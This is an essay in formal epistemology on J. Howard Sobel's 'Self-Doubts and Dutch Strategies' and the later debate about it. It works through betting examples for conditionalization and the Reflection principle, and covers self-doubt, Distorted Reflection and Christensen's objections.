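# Sobel's "Self-Doubts and Dutch Strategies": betting losses over time and doubts about one's own future judgement

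## How to build a Dutch strategy against an agent

"Self-Doubts and Dutch Strategies," a 1987 paper by the philosopher J. Howard Sobel, is about arguments that draw conclusions about rational belief from betting losses. In these arguments, a bookmaker offers a person several bets over time. She thinks each bet is fair when she takes it, but the bookmaker could have worked out at the start that she would lose money overall. Some philosophers have held that anyone who can be made to lose this way must have something wrong with her beliefs, and they have used the argument to support two rules. Conditionalization is a rule for changing one's degrees of belief in response to new evidence. Reflection, which Bas van Fraassen proposed in 1984, is a rule about how far to trust the opinions one may later hold.

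Sobel was interested in people with reason to distrust themselves. A person has self-doubt if she gives some probability to her degrees of belief being badly formed, or to their becoming so later, perhaps because she expects to be drunk or forgetful. Both rules are harder to defend in her case, although the bookmaker's scheme seems to work just as well against her as against anyone else.

### Fair bets and Dutch books

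A credence is a degree of belief, written as a number from 0 (certainty that something is false) to 1 (certainty that it is true). If an agent has credence 0.3 that a horse will win, a ticket that pays $100 if it wins and nothing otherwise is worth $30 to her. Buying at that price gives her, as she sees it, a 0.3 chance of gaining $70 and a 0.7 chance of losing $30, so the expected value is zero. A bet is fair if its expected value is zero by the agent's own credences at the time of the offer.

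The betting arguments assume an agent who cares only about money, values every dollar equally, and will buy or sell any fair bet, meaning one from which she expects neither gain nor loss. Gallow, in *Diachronic Dutch Books & Evidential Import*, notes that the last assumption only simplifies the arithmetic. It is enough if she accepts bets that look favourable to her, because the bookmaker can offer slightly better terms on each bet and still make a profit overall.

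Suppose an agent has credence 0.51 that the horse will win and also 0.51 that it will not. She will pay 51 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if it wins, and another 51 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if it doesn't. Together the tickets cost her $1.02 and are certain to pay exactly $1, the same totals used in an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. This is a Dutch book, a set of bets offered at one time, each fair by the agent's credences, that together guarantee a loss.

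The idea goes back to a passing remark by Frank Ramsey in the 1920s. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments*, it rests on a theorem that if someone's betting prices break the axioms of probability, some set of bets at those prices guarantees a loss to one side. In 1955 Lehman and Kemeny independently proved the converse, that no such set exists if the prices obey the axioms (given limits on which bets count). The argument needs the converse because if everybody faced a certain loss whatever their credences, the loss would be no reason to prefer one set of credences to another.

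Bets over time also require conditional probability. The probability of A given E, written P(A | E), is the credence that A and E are both true divided by the credence in E. It is the fair price for a bet on A that pays $1 if won and is refunded if E is false.

### Selling now, buying back later

The simplest example of a loss spread over time doesn't involve probabilities. Van Fraassen (1995), in *Belief and the Problem of Ulysses and the Sirens*, describes a boy, Pierino, who has blocks and marbles. Today he regards one block as worth three marbles, but he knows that in a year he will regard one marble as worth three blocks. So today he will give three marbles for one block, and in a year he will give nine blocks to get the three marbles back. He ends with the marbles he started with and eight fewer blocks, though he is indifferent to each exchange when he makes it. Van Fraassen calls this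 a "double trade". The same can happen with bets, because someone whose credences change will value the same bet differently on different days.

Losing money on bets made at different times does not by itself show that an agent is irrational, because sensible people change their credences all the time. In Gallow's example, an agent with credence 0.6 in A pays 60 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if A is true. Evidence then lowers her credence to 0.4, and she pays 60 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if A is false. She has spent $1.20 on two tickets that together pay exactly one dollar. This loss does not count against her, since the evidence might have raised her credence instead, and then she would not have bought the second ticket at that price. A bookmaker who knew only what she knew could not have planned on her loss.

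A Dutch strategy is a plan for offering an agent bets at different times, each fair when offered, that guarantees the agent an overall loss. The bookmaker must be able to draw up the plan at the beginning without knowing more than the agent does.

### Lewis's strategy against an agent who does not conditionalize

Conditionalization is the rule that an agent who learns E and nothing more should set their new credence in A equal to their old credence in A given E. David Lewis devised a Dutch strategy against agents who plan to update in any other way, and Paul Teller first reported it in print in 1973.

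Let E be the proposition that the favourite withdraws from a race, and A the proposition that a particular rival wins it. On Monday the agent has credence 0.5 in E and credence 0.6 in A given E, so her credence that both are true is 0.3. On Tuesday she will learn whether the favourite has withdrawn. If it has, conditionalization requires her new credence in A to be 0.6, but she plans to make it 0.4.

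With a stake of $100, the bookmaker's bets are these:

| Bet | Day | Price | Prize |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Monday | Agent pays $30 | Agent gets $100 if A and E are both true |
| 2 | Monday | Agent pays $30 | Agent gets $60 if E is false |
| 3 | Monday | Agent pays $10 | Agent gets $20 if E is true |
| 4 | Tuesday, only if E is true | Agent receives $40 | Agent pays $100 if A is true |

Each price is fair when the offer is made. On Monday her expected winnings are 0.3 × $100 from Bet 1, 0.5 × $60 from Bet 2 and 0.5 × $20 from Bet 3, which equal the prices she pays. On Tuesday her credence in A is 0.4, so $40 is a fair price for a $100 ticket on A.

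If the favourite runs, she has paid out $70 and collects $60 on Bet 2, so she is down $10. If the favourite withdraws, she has paid out $70, collects $20 on Bet 3 and receives $40 for Bet 4. She is again down $10, whatever the result of the race, because if she wins $100 on Bet 1, she owes $100 on Bet 4.

Bets 1 and 2 together are a conditional bet in which she pays $60 for a ticket on A and gets her $60 back if E is false. In Bet 4 the bookmaker buys that ticket back for $40. These three bets alone would cost her $20 if the favourite withdrew and nothing if it ran. Bet 3 moves half of that loss into the case where the favourite runs. In general the loss is the stake multiplied by P(E) and by the gap between P(A | E) and the planned credence, which here is $100 × 0.5 × 0.2 = $10. If the planned credence is too high instead of too low, the bookmaker takes the opposite side of every bet. An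 agent who plans to conditionalize has no such gap, and Brian Skyrms proved in 1987 that she is safe from strategies of this kind. Sobel's paper gives its own general proof.

### A plan, and evidence of the right shape

The bookmaker has to price Bet 3 on Monday, and the price depends on the figure of 0.4, so he must already know what the agent will do on Tuesday. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits van Fraassen, writing in 1989, with the point that an agent can therefore escape if she has no plan and settles on a new credence only when the news arrives. The bookmaker may guess that she will drop to 0.4 and sell her the first three bets. If she goes to 0.8 instead, Bet 4 costs him $80, and she finishes $30 ahead. He could decline to buy the ticket back, but then he is gambling on the race. Gallow also grants that an agent who picks her new credences at random is immune.

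The bookmaker can close part of this gap. If the agent has a definite probability of moving to 0.4 on learning E, a side bet that pays him when she departs from the plan can sometimes restore his profit. He still cannot guarantee a profit against an agent with no such probability. So the strategy supports a narrower rule than the usual one, namely that one should not *plan* to respond to evidence except by conditionalizing. *Dutch Book Arguments and Consistency* likewise presents the strategy as applying to someone who updates by a rule. *Dutch Strategy Theorems for Conditionalization and Superconditionalization* (2018) agrees with van Fraassen and restates the norm accordingly as Plan Conditionalization, a name borrowed from Kenny Easwaran. The norm applies to an agent who knows that her evidence will come from a certain list and already has a plan for each item, and it requires the plan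 for each item to match her present credences given that item. This is a large concession, because someone who never made a plan, and whose credences change erratically from day to day, does not violate the norm.

It also matters whether the possible evidence forms a partition, meaning that exactly one of the propositions the agent might learn is true, and the agent will learn which. The race example meets this condition, because the agent will learn either that the favourite has withdrawn or that it is running, and these cannot both be true. Gallow shows that without a partition the argument can be used against conditionalization itself.

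In Gallow's example, you are about to enter a room that contains a green cube, a green sphere or a blue sphere, and you have a credence of 1/3 in each possibility. The room will either be dark, so that you can only feel the object's shape, or lit so that you can see only its colour. A truthful friend who has already been inside tells you that you will learn either that the object is green or that it is spherical. Both are true if it is a green sphere.

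Conditionalizing raises your credence in the green sphere to 1/2 whether you learn "green", which rules out the blue sphere, or "spherical", which rules out the green cube. The bookmaker can therefore foresee the rise without knowing which you will learn. Beforehand he pays you $20 for a ticket that returns $60 if the object is a green sphere. Afterwards he sells you an identical ticket for $30. The tickets cancel, and you have lost $10.

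Gallow then varies the friend's remark. If the friend had said that you would learn "green or blue", or "cubical or spherical", the possible evidence would have formed a partition, and Lewis's strategy would have guaranteed you a loss for *not* conditionalizing. Your starting credences can be the same in all three versions. Gallow assumes that the friend's remark does not alter them, but says that the difficulty would remain without this assumption. If the right response to learning "green" depends only on your earlier credences and on what you learned, it must be the same whichever remark you heard. However, avoiding sure losses requires different responses. Gallow concludes that one cannot accept both conditionalization as a rule for all evidence and the premise that ideally rational agents are never open to a Dutch strategy.

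One might object that a person who feels a sphere in the dark learns more than "it is spherical". She also learns that the room is dark, and "dark" and "lit" do form a partition. Lewis seems to have thought something like this about the ideal case, since his argument concerned a "superhuman" subject who never mistakes what her evidence is. So Gallow's result has force to the extent that an agent can have evidence without being able to tell that it is all the evidence she has. Timothy Williamson has argued that inexact perception puts us in that position, and this does not seem far-fetched for ordinary people.

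### Van Fraassen's strategy for Reflection

Conditionalization concerns what to do when evidence arrives. Reflection concerns what to think now about the credences one may have later, however they come about. Where P is the agent's present credence and P_t her credence at some later time t, van Fraassen's principle is

P(A | P_t(A) = r) = r.

Reflection requires that one's present credence in A, supposing one's later credence in A will be r, be r. So today's credence must equal the average of the credences one might have later, weighted by how likely each is. The participant waiting outside Gallow's room cannot easily satisfy this requirement if she also plans to conditionalize. She knows that her credence in the green sphere will rise to 1/2, so Reflection requires her to raise it to 1/2 now. But if she starts at 1/2, either piece of evidence would raise her credence to 2/3, and if she starts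 at 2/3, it would raise it to 4/5, and so on without end. Matthias Hild used cases like this to argue that Reflection and conditionalization conflict.

The Dutch strategy for Reflection has the same design as Lewis's, with the agent's own later credence in the place of E. David Christensen, a philosopher who went on to reject the argument, gives a version with small numbers. An agent thinks there is a 0.2 chance that tomorrow her credence in rain will be 0.5. Supposing that it will be, her credence in rain is now only 0.25, where Reflection demands 0.5. The bookmaker offers three bets:

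- Today she puts up $2 against his $8 that tomorrow's credence will be 0.5. With a 0.2 chance of winning, this is fair.
- Also today, she puts up $30 against his $10 that it will not rain, with the bet void unless tomorrow's credence is 0.5. On that supposition she thinks "no rain" three times as likely as rain, so this is fair too.
- Tomorrow, if her credence is indeed 0.5, she puts up $20 against his $20 that it *will* rain.

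If tomorrow's credence is anything other than 0.5, she loses the $2 and no other bet takes effect. If it is 0.5 and it rains, she wins $8, loses $30 and wins $20, a net loss of $2. If it is 0.5 and stays dry, she wins $8, wins $10 and loses $20, again a net loss of $2. In effect, she bets against rain at one price today and, if her credence is 0.5 tomorrow, bets on rain at another. The small first bet ensures that she also loses money if her credence is not 0.5.

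Many philosophers who accept the other betting arguments resist this one, because Reflection seems to require trust in opinions that one expects to form while drugged or forgetful. Van Fraassen knew that the principle was hard to believe, and in 1984 he also defended it with an account of what a credence is. He held that stating a credence is making a commitment, much like a promise, rather than reporting a fact about one's own mind. A person of integrity, on his view, stands behind her commitments, including those she might make later. In his example, someone who says "if I promised to marry you, I still might not do it" undermines her own standing as a maker of promises. He thought that someone who says "if I came to be 50% confident of rain, rain would still be only 25% likely" similarly undermines her standing as a holder of opinions.

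By 1995 van Fraassen no longer wanted to rest the case on bets, because they brought in a model of decision-making that he thought might be too simple. He kept the appeal to integrity. If a weather forecaster announces a 50% chance of rain on the evening news, while his own procedures guarantee that the figure will be below 20% by morning, whatever data come in overnight, he has a defect to correct whether or not anybody bets against him. Van Fraassen says the forecaster's professional integrity is at stake.

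The forecaster is a persuasive case, but he regards his morning figure as the better informed of the two. The promise analogy also has to cover people who expect their later opinions to be worse, and Maher (1992), in *Diachronic Rationality*, argues that it fails there. Maher accepts that a credence is a kind of commitment. If you think A more probable than not, and you like money, you are committed to choosing a ticket that pays if A is true over one that pays if A is false. But the commitment is to choose that way now, and you may revise the credence tomorrow without breaking it. An agent who violates Reflection declines today to endorse a commitment that she might have tomorrow, but she does not predict that she will act against the commitments she has then. Maher suggests that she is more like someone who says, "If I ever decided to marry you, I would be making a foolish choice." A person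 can say this and still keep every promise she makes.

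## What the loss says about the agent: Sobel on self-doubt and ideal rationality

Given Maher's point about promises, a person who expects her later opinions to be poor may be breaking no commitment, but she will still lose money if she takes the bookmaker's bets. Sobel's 1987 paper in the *Australasian Journal of Philosophy* concerns what that loss shows about her.

The paper contains a general proof that anyone who violates Reflection is open to a Dutch strategy. David Christensen, who quoted the paper in his 1991 criticism of such arguments, reports that Sobel took Reflection to be an aspect of a rational ideal, which only the "intellectually imperfect" violate. On this account, Sobel defended the principle as a standard for ideal agents.

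Self-doubt makes no difference to the arithmetic. Briggs (2009), in *Distorted Reflection*, derives the same formula for the loss as in Lewis's strategy, and the reason for the gap between the two credences does not enter into it. Someone who discounts her midnight opinions because she expects to be drunk loses exactly as much as someone who discounts them on a whim. (Not everyone agrees that the loss is certain. According to *Reflecting on Diachronic Dutch Books* (2016), it looks certain only because philosophers have considered too narrow a range of gambling scenarios.)

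### Inconsistent or imperfect

Sobel returned to the subject in *Conditional Probabilities, Conditionalization, and Dutch Books* (Sobel 1990), where he considered bets against "known non-conditionalizers", people who the bookmaker knows don't update by conditionalization. He asked "what, if anything, would be wrong" with a person who could lose like this. In *On the significance of conditional probabilities* (Sobel 1996), he argued that something must be wrong with such a person.

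The 1996 paper begins from the orthodox view that a person's conditional credences reflect what she takes the evidence to show. If so, the agent in Lewis's strategy whose credence drops to 0.4 when the favourite withdraws has departed from her own view of the evidence, and this looks like a fault even if nobody offers her bets.

Sobel also relates Dutch books and Dutch strategies to inconsistency and imperfection in the agent. The agent who had credence 0.51 both that a horse would win and that it would not was inconsistent in Ramsey's sense. A person who expects to misjudge her evidence tonight seems better described as imperfect than inconsistent, because her present credences may obey every axiom of probability and include an accurate estimate of how badly she will think later.

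An inconsistent person has a reason to change her credences now, but an imperfect person may not, and imitating an ideal agent could make her opinions worse. Briggs compares her to someone who sees that angels never apologise for past mistakes. A person without an angel's virtues would be unwise to adopt the same policy. Similarly, an ideal agent trusts her later opinions because they will deserve trust, so someone whose later opinions won't deserve it should not copy her.

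### Why an ideal agent satisfies Reflection

It is possible to show without any bets that a suitably ideal agent satisfies Reflection, and the proof also helps to identify which doubts matter. Briggs calls the result Qualified Reflection. It states that an agent must satisfy Reflection *provided* she is certain of two things:

- she will conditionalize on whatever she learns, at least as far as A is concerned;
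- whatever she learns will be true.

There are also three background assumptions: the agent knows her present credences for certain, her possible evidence forms a partition, and she can reasonably be certain that conditionalization is the right way to update.

The derivation is short. Since she is certain that she will conditionalize, she knows that her later credence in A will be r only if she learns something that already supports A to degree r by her present lights. Call the propositions that would do this B₁ to Bₖ. Since she is also certain that she will learn the one true member of the partition, she will learn one of these propositions exactly when one of them is true. So supposing that her later credence will be r is the same, for her, as supposing that one of B₁ to Bₖ is true. By the probability axioms,

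P(A | P_t(A) = r) = [P(A | B₁)P(B₁) + … + P(A | Bₖ)P(Bₖ)] / [P(B₁) + … + P(Bₖ)].

Each conditional credence on the right equals r, so the expression, which is an average of them, also equals r.

Suppose a fair die has landed out of your sight, and let A be the proposition that it shows 1 or 3. Someone reliable is about to tell you whether the number is low (1 or 2), middle (3 or 4) or high (5 or 6). If you hear "low" or "middle", your credence in A will become 1/2, and if you hear "high" it will become 0. Now suppose that your later credence will be 1/2. Then the die shows 1, 2, 3 or 4. Two of those four numbers make A true, so your present credence in A on that supposition is 1/2, as Reflection requires.

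The assumption about partitions matters, as the case of the participant outside Gallow's room shows. An ideal agent in Sobel's sense therefore needs favourable circumstances as well as a well-ordered mind.

### A 10% chance of a bad update

Maher devised an example that Briggs works through with numbers. Your friend Persi, a magician, is going to tell you how a fair coin landed. You are 90% sure that he knows, and if he doesn't, he will guess. He speaks slowly when he knows and quickly when he is guessing, so a careful listener could tell which he is doing. But Persi is so persuasive that you expect to believe him completely either way.

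In 200 such conversations, Persi will report heads about 100 times. In 90 of these he knows that the coin landed heads, and in the other 10 he is guessing and is right about 5 times. So your present credence in heads, on the supposition that you will become certain of heads, should be 0.95. Reflection requires it to be 1.

A bookmaker can make money from the gap. Today you will sell him, for $95, a ticket that pays $100 if the coin landed heads, with the sale cancelled unless you become certain of heads. If you do become certain, you will buy the ticket back for $100. He spreads the $5 loss over both outcomes with a side bet, so you lose $2.50 however the coin landed.

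You could stop him by raising today's conditional credence to 1, but you would then be treating Persi's guesses as knowledge, which is the mistake you expect to make later. The better remedy is to pay attention to how fast Persi talks. Your credence would then go to 1 after a slow report of heads and stay at 0.5 after a quick one, and Reflection would hold in both cases. An ideal agent would listen to him this way. If you know that you won't manage to, 0.95 remains the right credence, and you remain open to the loss. I think this example best supports Sobel's way of putting things, because your fault lies in how you will listen to Persi, while your present estimate of 0.95 is correct.

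Briggs generalises the correction in a principle called Distorted Reflection:

P(A | P_t(A) = r) = r − D.

Here D is the average amount by which you expect a later credence of r to exceed what your evidence will support, judged by your present conditional credences. In the example, you expect to be 0.5 too high in a tenth of the cases and right in the rest, so D is 0.05. D would also be 0.05 if Persi's speech gave no clues, because each report of heads would then support a credence of 0.95 and yours would be 0.05 too high every time.

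Distorted Reflection follows from the probability axioms alone, so even the most self-doubting agent can satisfy it. She can't use it to work out how reliable she is. It does show that Qualified Reflection's certainty requirement is less damaging than it looks. Hardly anyone is certain that she will always conditionalize, but a small doubt makes little difference. If the chance that Persi is guessing were 1%, the right credence would be 0.995, and an agent who followed Reflection would be only slightly wrong.

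### Doubts that do and do not matter

D can also be zero when an agent expects to make mistakes. Mitchell Green and Christopher Hitchcock's Rational Joe sometimes misjudges his evidence but thinks he is as likely to overrate it as to underrate it. Suppose his later credence in A will be 0.7, and he thinks his evidence will then be equally likely to support 0.6 or 0.8. The errors cancel, and his present credence on that supposition is 0.7. So a person can doubt her later judgement and still satisfy Reflection, as long as she does not expect to err more in one direction than the other. Briggs regards this as something of a lucky coincidence, because it comes from Joe's ignorance of how he will go wrong and not from confidence that he will reason well.

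Doubts about one's present judgement work differently again. Luc Bovens imagined a scientist at a small-town university who thinks she has strong evidence for a groundbreaking hypothesis. She knows that most scientists in her position come to doubt their discoveries within three months, and with good reason. Briggs says she should lower her confidence today if she expects the later evidence to be true and not misleading and expects to respond to it properly. This seems right to me. Expecting contrary evidence is not the same as having it, but she already has evidence that discoveries like hers usually fail, and she has no reason to think her later self will be the worse judge.

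Forgetting is harder to fit into Sobel's division between ideal and imperfect agents. In William Talbott's example, someone eating spaghetti knows that she will later forget the meal. She will remember only that she has spaghetti one night in ten, so her credence that she had it that night will be 0.1. She would be foolish to adopt that credence while looking at her plate. Her later self will reason sensibly from the evidence she has left, but one can at least say that a perfect mind would not have lost the rest.

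Even that reply is unavailable in a case from Frank Arntzenius. Monks toss a fair coin to decide whether a traveller will reach Shangri-la by the mountains or by the sea. If she goes by sea, they will replace her memories of the trip with false memories of the mountains. She goes by the mountains, so the monks leave her memory alone and her recollection on arrival is true. Her credence that she came that way still drops from certainty to 1/2, because she would have the same memories if she had come by sea. She foresaw this drop while walking through the mountains, and she was right not to let it affect what she believed there.

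Briggs counts this as a failure to conditionalize, and formally it is one, since conditionalizing never lowers a credence of 1. But I find it hard to say what is intellectually wrong with the traveller. She has forgotten nothing, and given what she knows about the monks, 1/2 is a sensible credence on arrival. If we insist that an ideal agent would never be in her position, the ideal depends on what other people would have done to her if a coin had landed differently. If so, "only the intellectually imperfect violate Reflection" is too strong as a claim about people's minds.

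Briggs uses "self-doubt" in a narrower sense than the one defined earlier. Agents are self-doubting in this sense when they suspect that their beliefs are incoherent, including incoherent over time because they did not conditionalize. Someone who violates Reflection suspects herself of such incoherence, whether or not it occurs. Briggs denies that this suspicion is always a fault. It may be regrettable to be in a situation where one's judgement will fail, but a person in that situation is right to doubt herself.

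Another difficulty, which Christensen (2007) points out in *Does Murphy's Law Apply in Epistemology?*, is that a cognitively perfect agent might still be uncertain that she is perfect. Suppose you would notice how quickly Persi was speaking and would discount his guesses, but you are not sure that you would. Your present credences then violate Reflection, although your updating would be faultless. To keep Sobel's claim, we must either treat this self-doubt as an imperfection or require an ideal agent to be certain that she is ideal. Neither option is attractive if she has good evidence that she might be unreliable, since ignoring that evidence would also be a fault.

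The assumption that the agent knows her own present credences raises a similar question. Critics of the betting argument for Reflection say that it depends on this assumption, which they find implausible. Zollman and Dorst (2024), in *Reflection, Introspection, and Book*, trace the disagreement to whether agents who lack such self-knowledge are still known to act reliably on their credences. The bookmaker needs the agent to accept the bets that her credences make fair, and she might not if she is unsure what her credences are.

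### Reflection as a diagnosis

Huttegger (2013), in *In Defense of Reflection*, accepts that it can be reasonable to violate Reflection but argues that this is no objection to the principle. He follows Ramsey in treating the loss from a Dutch book as a sign that the agent has put different prices on bets that are equivalent by her own standards; the money itself is not what matters. Huttegger extends this to beliefs over time, so he uses "inconsistent" more broadly than I did above. If your present credences are coherent and a Dutch strategy still works against you, the defect is in how you will update.

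On this view, the argument for Reflection gives the right result even in the cases that seem to refute it. Ulysses knows that the Sirens' song will distort his beliefs, and his present credences do not match the ones he expects to have. The betting argument correctly shows that he expects to update irrationally. It would lead to an absurd conclusion only if it also required him to fix the mismatch by adopting the distorted beliefs in advance, and Huttegger denies that it does.

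He also distinguishes epistemic rationality, which concerns only how well one forms beliefs, from rationality all things considered. Forgetting is a small epistemic failure in his view, but tolerating it may be better than taking the trouble to prevent it. Most people, for example, sensibly don't keep a written record of every dinner they eat. Huttegger argues that nobody can violate Reflection while also thinking that she will form her later credences in an epistemically rational way. He limits this claim to cases where the agent can already express everything she might come to learn.

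This defence weakens Reflection considerably. Van Fraassen meant the principle to constrain what a person believes now, but on Huttegger's reading a self-doubter may leave her present beliefs unchanged. Still, this reading explains why Reflection seems compelling when we imagine learning from a careful experiment and absurd when we imagine being drunk.

Huttegger supports the principle with a second argument, based on accuracy instead of bets. He measures a credence's inaccuracy by the square of its distance from the truth, which counts as 1 if the proposition is true and 0 if it is false. The agent's present credence in rain is 0.25 on the supposition that her credence tomorrow will be 0.5. On that supposition, she expects a credence of 0.5 to have an inaccuracy of 0.25, and a credence of 0.25 to have an inaccuracy of only 0.1875. So, judged by her present credences, 0.5 is the wrong credence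 to have in that situation. In general, a later credence has the lowest expected inaccuracy only if it satisfies Reflection.

Unlike the proof of Qualified Reflection, this argument does not need a list of the things the agent might learn, so it also covers what Brian Skyrms called black-box learning, in which she cannot say in advance what will change her mind, perhaps because she is only going to think the matter over. But the argument ranks the credences she might adopt as if she were free to choose among them. Someone who expects to be drunk at midnight may know that a credence of 0.25 would be more accurate then, and also that hers will be 0.5.

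## Whether earlier and later beliefs must agree: Christensen's objection

Sobel and Huttegger both thought the bookmaker's profit revealed some fault in the self-doubter, either in her present beliefs or in the way she will change them. David Christensen disagreed in "Clever Bookies and Coherent Beliefs" (*Philosophical Review*, 1991). He accepted the arithmetic but objected that a loss spread over two times shows only that the agent's beliefs at those times don't fit together, and that nobody had explained why they should.

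### Counterexamples to Reflection

Suppose you have just swallowed a drug called LSQ. In an hour it will make you confident that you can fly, but it won't enable you to fly or impair the rest of your thinking. Supposing that your credence that you can fly will then be 0.99, Reflection requires you to have credence 0.99 now that you will be able to fly in an hour. The sensible credence is close to zero, because the drug would produce the belief whether or not it was true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that someone who obeyed Reflection here would be neglecting her evidence about her own reliability.

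Another of Christensen's examples involves no drug. Many more people have believed that they were the Messiah than have been the Messiah. Anyone who knows this should think that if he ever became convinced that he was the Messiah, he would almost certainly be wrong. But Reflection requires him to be convinced that he is the Messiah, on the supposition that he will become convinced of it.

Reflection can even contradict the probability axioms. Let N be the proposition that at noon tomorrow you will have no credence above 0.90, and suppose that your credence in N at noon will be 0.95. That credence is itself above 0.90, so N is false. The axioms therefore require

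P(N | P_t(N) = 0.95) = 0,

while Reflection requires 0.95. You can satisfy both only by giving no probability at all to having that credence at noon, which leaves the conditional credence undefined. Someone with perfect logic and perfect self-knowledge would never have a credence of 0.95 in N. But the axioms do not require you to be certain that you will be such a person tomorrow.

William Talbott's forgetful spaghetti-eater also violates Reflection, although she expects to reason perfectly well. Spohn's *A Generalization of the Reflection Principle* (2023) keeps van Fraassen's principle for learning and other favourable changes of opinion, and adds a similar backward-looking principle for forgetting and other unfavourable changes. The backward-looking principle seems right for the spaghetti-eater, since her later self has more reason to defer to her earlier self than the reverse.

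Green and Hitchcock (1994), in *Reflections on reflection*, were more sympathetic to Reflection than Christensen was. They set the betting argument aside and argued that, on a proper interpretation of the principle, it remains open whether Christensen's cases are counterexamples. But their defence offers little support for van Fraassen's own account of credences as commitments. They thought that Reflection makes sense if statements of credence simply describe the speaker's state of mind, and that the commitment view is not especially well suited to it.

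### A drug that was never in the coffee

Sobel defended Reflection as a standard for ideal agents, and argued that a person on LSQ is plainly not ideal. Christensen replied that the example counts against Reflection even if nobody ever takes the drug.

Suppose a reliable friend tells an ideally rational woman that her coffee contained the drug LSQ. She gives his warning some weight, so she thinks there is a fair chance that in an hour she will be confident she can fly. She also thinks that, if so, she will be wrong, and this violates Reflection. But the friend has mixed up the cups. Her coffee had no LSQ in it, and she never forms an unreasonable belief. Her friend isn't irrational either, since he made an honest mistake. Yet a bookmaker could still have made money from her by the usual strategy.

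To maintain that only imperfect agents violate Reflection, Sobel would have to say that an ideal agent would ignore the warning, however trustworthy the friend. That is hard to accept as ideal rationality. Huttegger also cannot say that the woman's loss in this example reveals a fault in how she will update, because there isn't one, though it may reveal that she *expects* to update badly.

### Calcification and Solidarity

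Christensen treated a betting loss as a symptom of inconsistent beliefs. When an agent has credence 0.51 that a horse will win and credence 0.51 that it won't, the loss reveals an inconsistency among beliefs she holds at the same time. We already think such beliefs ought to be consistent, so the loss indicates a defect. But a bookmaker can profit from inconsistency in any collection of beliefs, including collections that nobody thinks should be consistent, so the profit can't establish that a given collection ought to be consistent.

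Under a rule that Christensen called Calcification, a person's credences must never change. A bookmaker who foresees every change of mind can profit from anyone who breaks the rule. If he knows that your credence in rain will rise from 0.25 today to 0.5 tomorrow, he bets on rain with you today, staking $1 against your $3, and bets against it tomorrow, with each of you staking $2. You lose $1 whether or not it rains, but nobody would conclude from this that people should stop changing their minds.

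A defender of Reflection can answer that this bookmaker has to know which way your credence will move, whereas van Fraassen's bookmaker has a plan that succeeds whatever your later credence turns out to be. Christensen's second comparison addresses this reply. He imagined shopping with his wife when his credence in rain was 25% and hers was 50%. A bookmaker who made the two bets just described, one with each of them, would take $1 from the couple. The corresponding rule, Solidarity, requires your credence in A, supposing that your spouse's credence in A is r, to be r.

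The bookmaker doesn't need to know the wife's credence in advance either. Suppose the husband thinks there is a 0.2 chance that her credence in rain is 0.5, and on that supposition his own credence in rain is 0.25. The bookmaker can then use the bets from the Reflection example, with the wife in the place of tomorrow's self:

| Who bets | Terms | When the bet applies |
|---|---|---|
| Husband | Stakes $2 against $8 that his wife's credence in rain is 0.5 | Always |
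| Husband | Stakes $30 against $10 that it will not rain | Only if her credence is 0.5 |
| Wife | Stakes $20 against $20 that it will rain | Only if her credence is 0.5 |

The sums are the same as before, so the couple loses $2 in every case. Each bet was fair by the credences of the person who took it, and the plan covered every credence the wife might have had. Yet husbands and wives have no general obligation to defer to each other about the weather. So a plan that works whatever the later credence is provides no better evidence of irrationality than one that requires foreseeing that credence.

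Christensen accepted that the betting argument for conditionalization fails for the same reason. In a variant of the race example, the husband makes Monday's bets and his wife makes Tuesday's. His credence that the rival will win if the favourite withdraws is 0.6, and he knows that hers will be 0.4 if the favourite does withdraw. Their joint account loses the same $10. This shows that defenders of conditionalization need another argument for it, not that the rule is bad. *Dutch Book Arguments and Consistency* draws on Christensen's paper when it compares the betting argument for conditionalization unfavourably with the one for the probability axioms.

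### Planned departures and foreseen ones

Many philosophers find this consequence unacceptable. Susan Vineberg, who wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on the subject, thinks that someone who *plans* to depart from conditionalization has a defect, even if someone who merely changes her mind does not. On Monday the agent's credence in the rival's victory, given that the favourite withdraws, is 0.6. If she has also adopted a rule that will set her credence in that victory to 0.4 when she learns of the withdrawal, the conflict is between a credence and a rule that she holds at the same time, so Christensen's point about different times seems not to apply.

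Vineberg grants that the clash is less like ordinary inconsistency than a violation of the probability axioms is, because 0.4 is a credence the agent will come to have, not her conditional credence on Monday. She also grants that announcing a deviant rule could sometimes be sensible, for instance if it brought some outside reward.

Skyrms (1993) makes a related criticism and names Christensen as one of its targets. Coherence in Lewis's theorem applies to an "epistemic strategy", meaning the agent's credences today together with her rule for revising them. Skyrms thinks people become sceptical about coherence over time when they look only at today's credence and the later one.

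The difference in these replies is that the agent on Monday has adopted a response that conflicts with her own view of the evidence, while the husband only predicts his wife's response to the news. This makes the agent look less reasonable than the husband. But it doesn't support Reflection, because the person who has swallowed LSQ is in the husband's position. She predicts that she will believe she can fly, but she doesn't plan to respond to evidence that way. Christensen's account of betting losses also survives these replies mostly intact. The bookmaker takes $10 in both versions of the race, so the difference between them must be the agent's endorsement of the rule.

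In reply to the critics, van Fraassen (1995) observed that most of their examples resembled the story of Ulysses and the Sirens. He also weakened the principle to require only that your present opinion lie within the range of opinions you think you may come to have. This helps someone who is unsure whether the LSQ will work, because her present credence in flying can lie between the credences she will have if it works and if it doesn't, but not someone who is sure that it will work, since her only possible later credence is 0.99.

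In her case, van Fraassen has to rely on his appeal to integrity, which is more plausible for revisions she makes herself than for those a drug causes. If the principle covers only revisions she makes herself, the LSQ case is no longer a counterexample, but the principle then does not apply to the people whose self-doubt made it controversial. If it covers both kinds, it is unclear why integrity should require anyone to stand behind the effects of a drug.

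### Is a future self like a spouse?

The comparison with a married couple may seem unfair, since your future self will live with the results of your bets and you can make plans for her. Darrell Rowbottom used Christensen's example against him on similar grounds. He argued that a couple with a joint account would be irrational if they kept losing money to a bookmaker when they could easily have talked to each other first. Rowbottom said that he discussed any sizeable investment with his wife for this reason.

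Easwaran and Stern generalize this in *Diachronic and Interpersonal Coherence*. They hold that credences ought to fit together whenever the people who have them, or one person at different times, share a goal and can coordinate. Christensen and his wife may reasonably disagree about rain while they are in the car park, but once they are in the shop buying a single meal, it matters that they agree. If she expects sun and buys strawberries and cheese for a picnic, while he expects rain and buys the ingredients for a roast, they will waste money and eat at most one of the meals.

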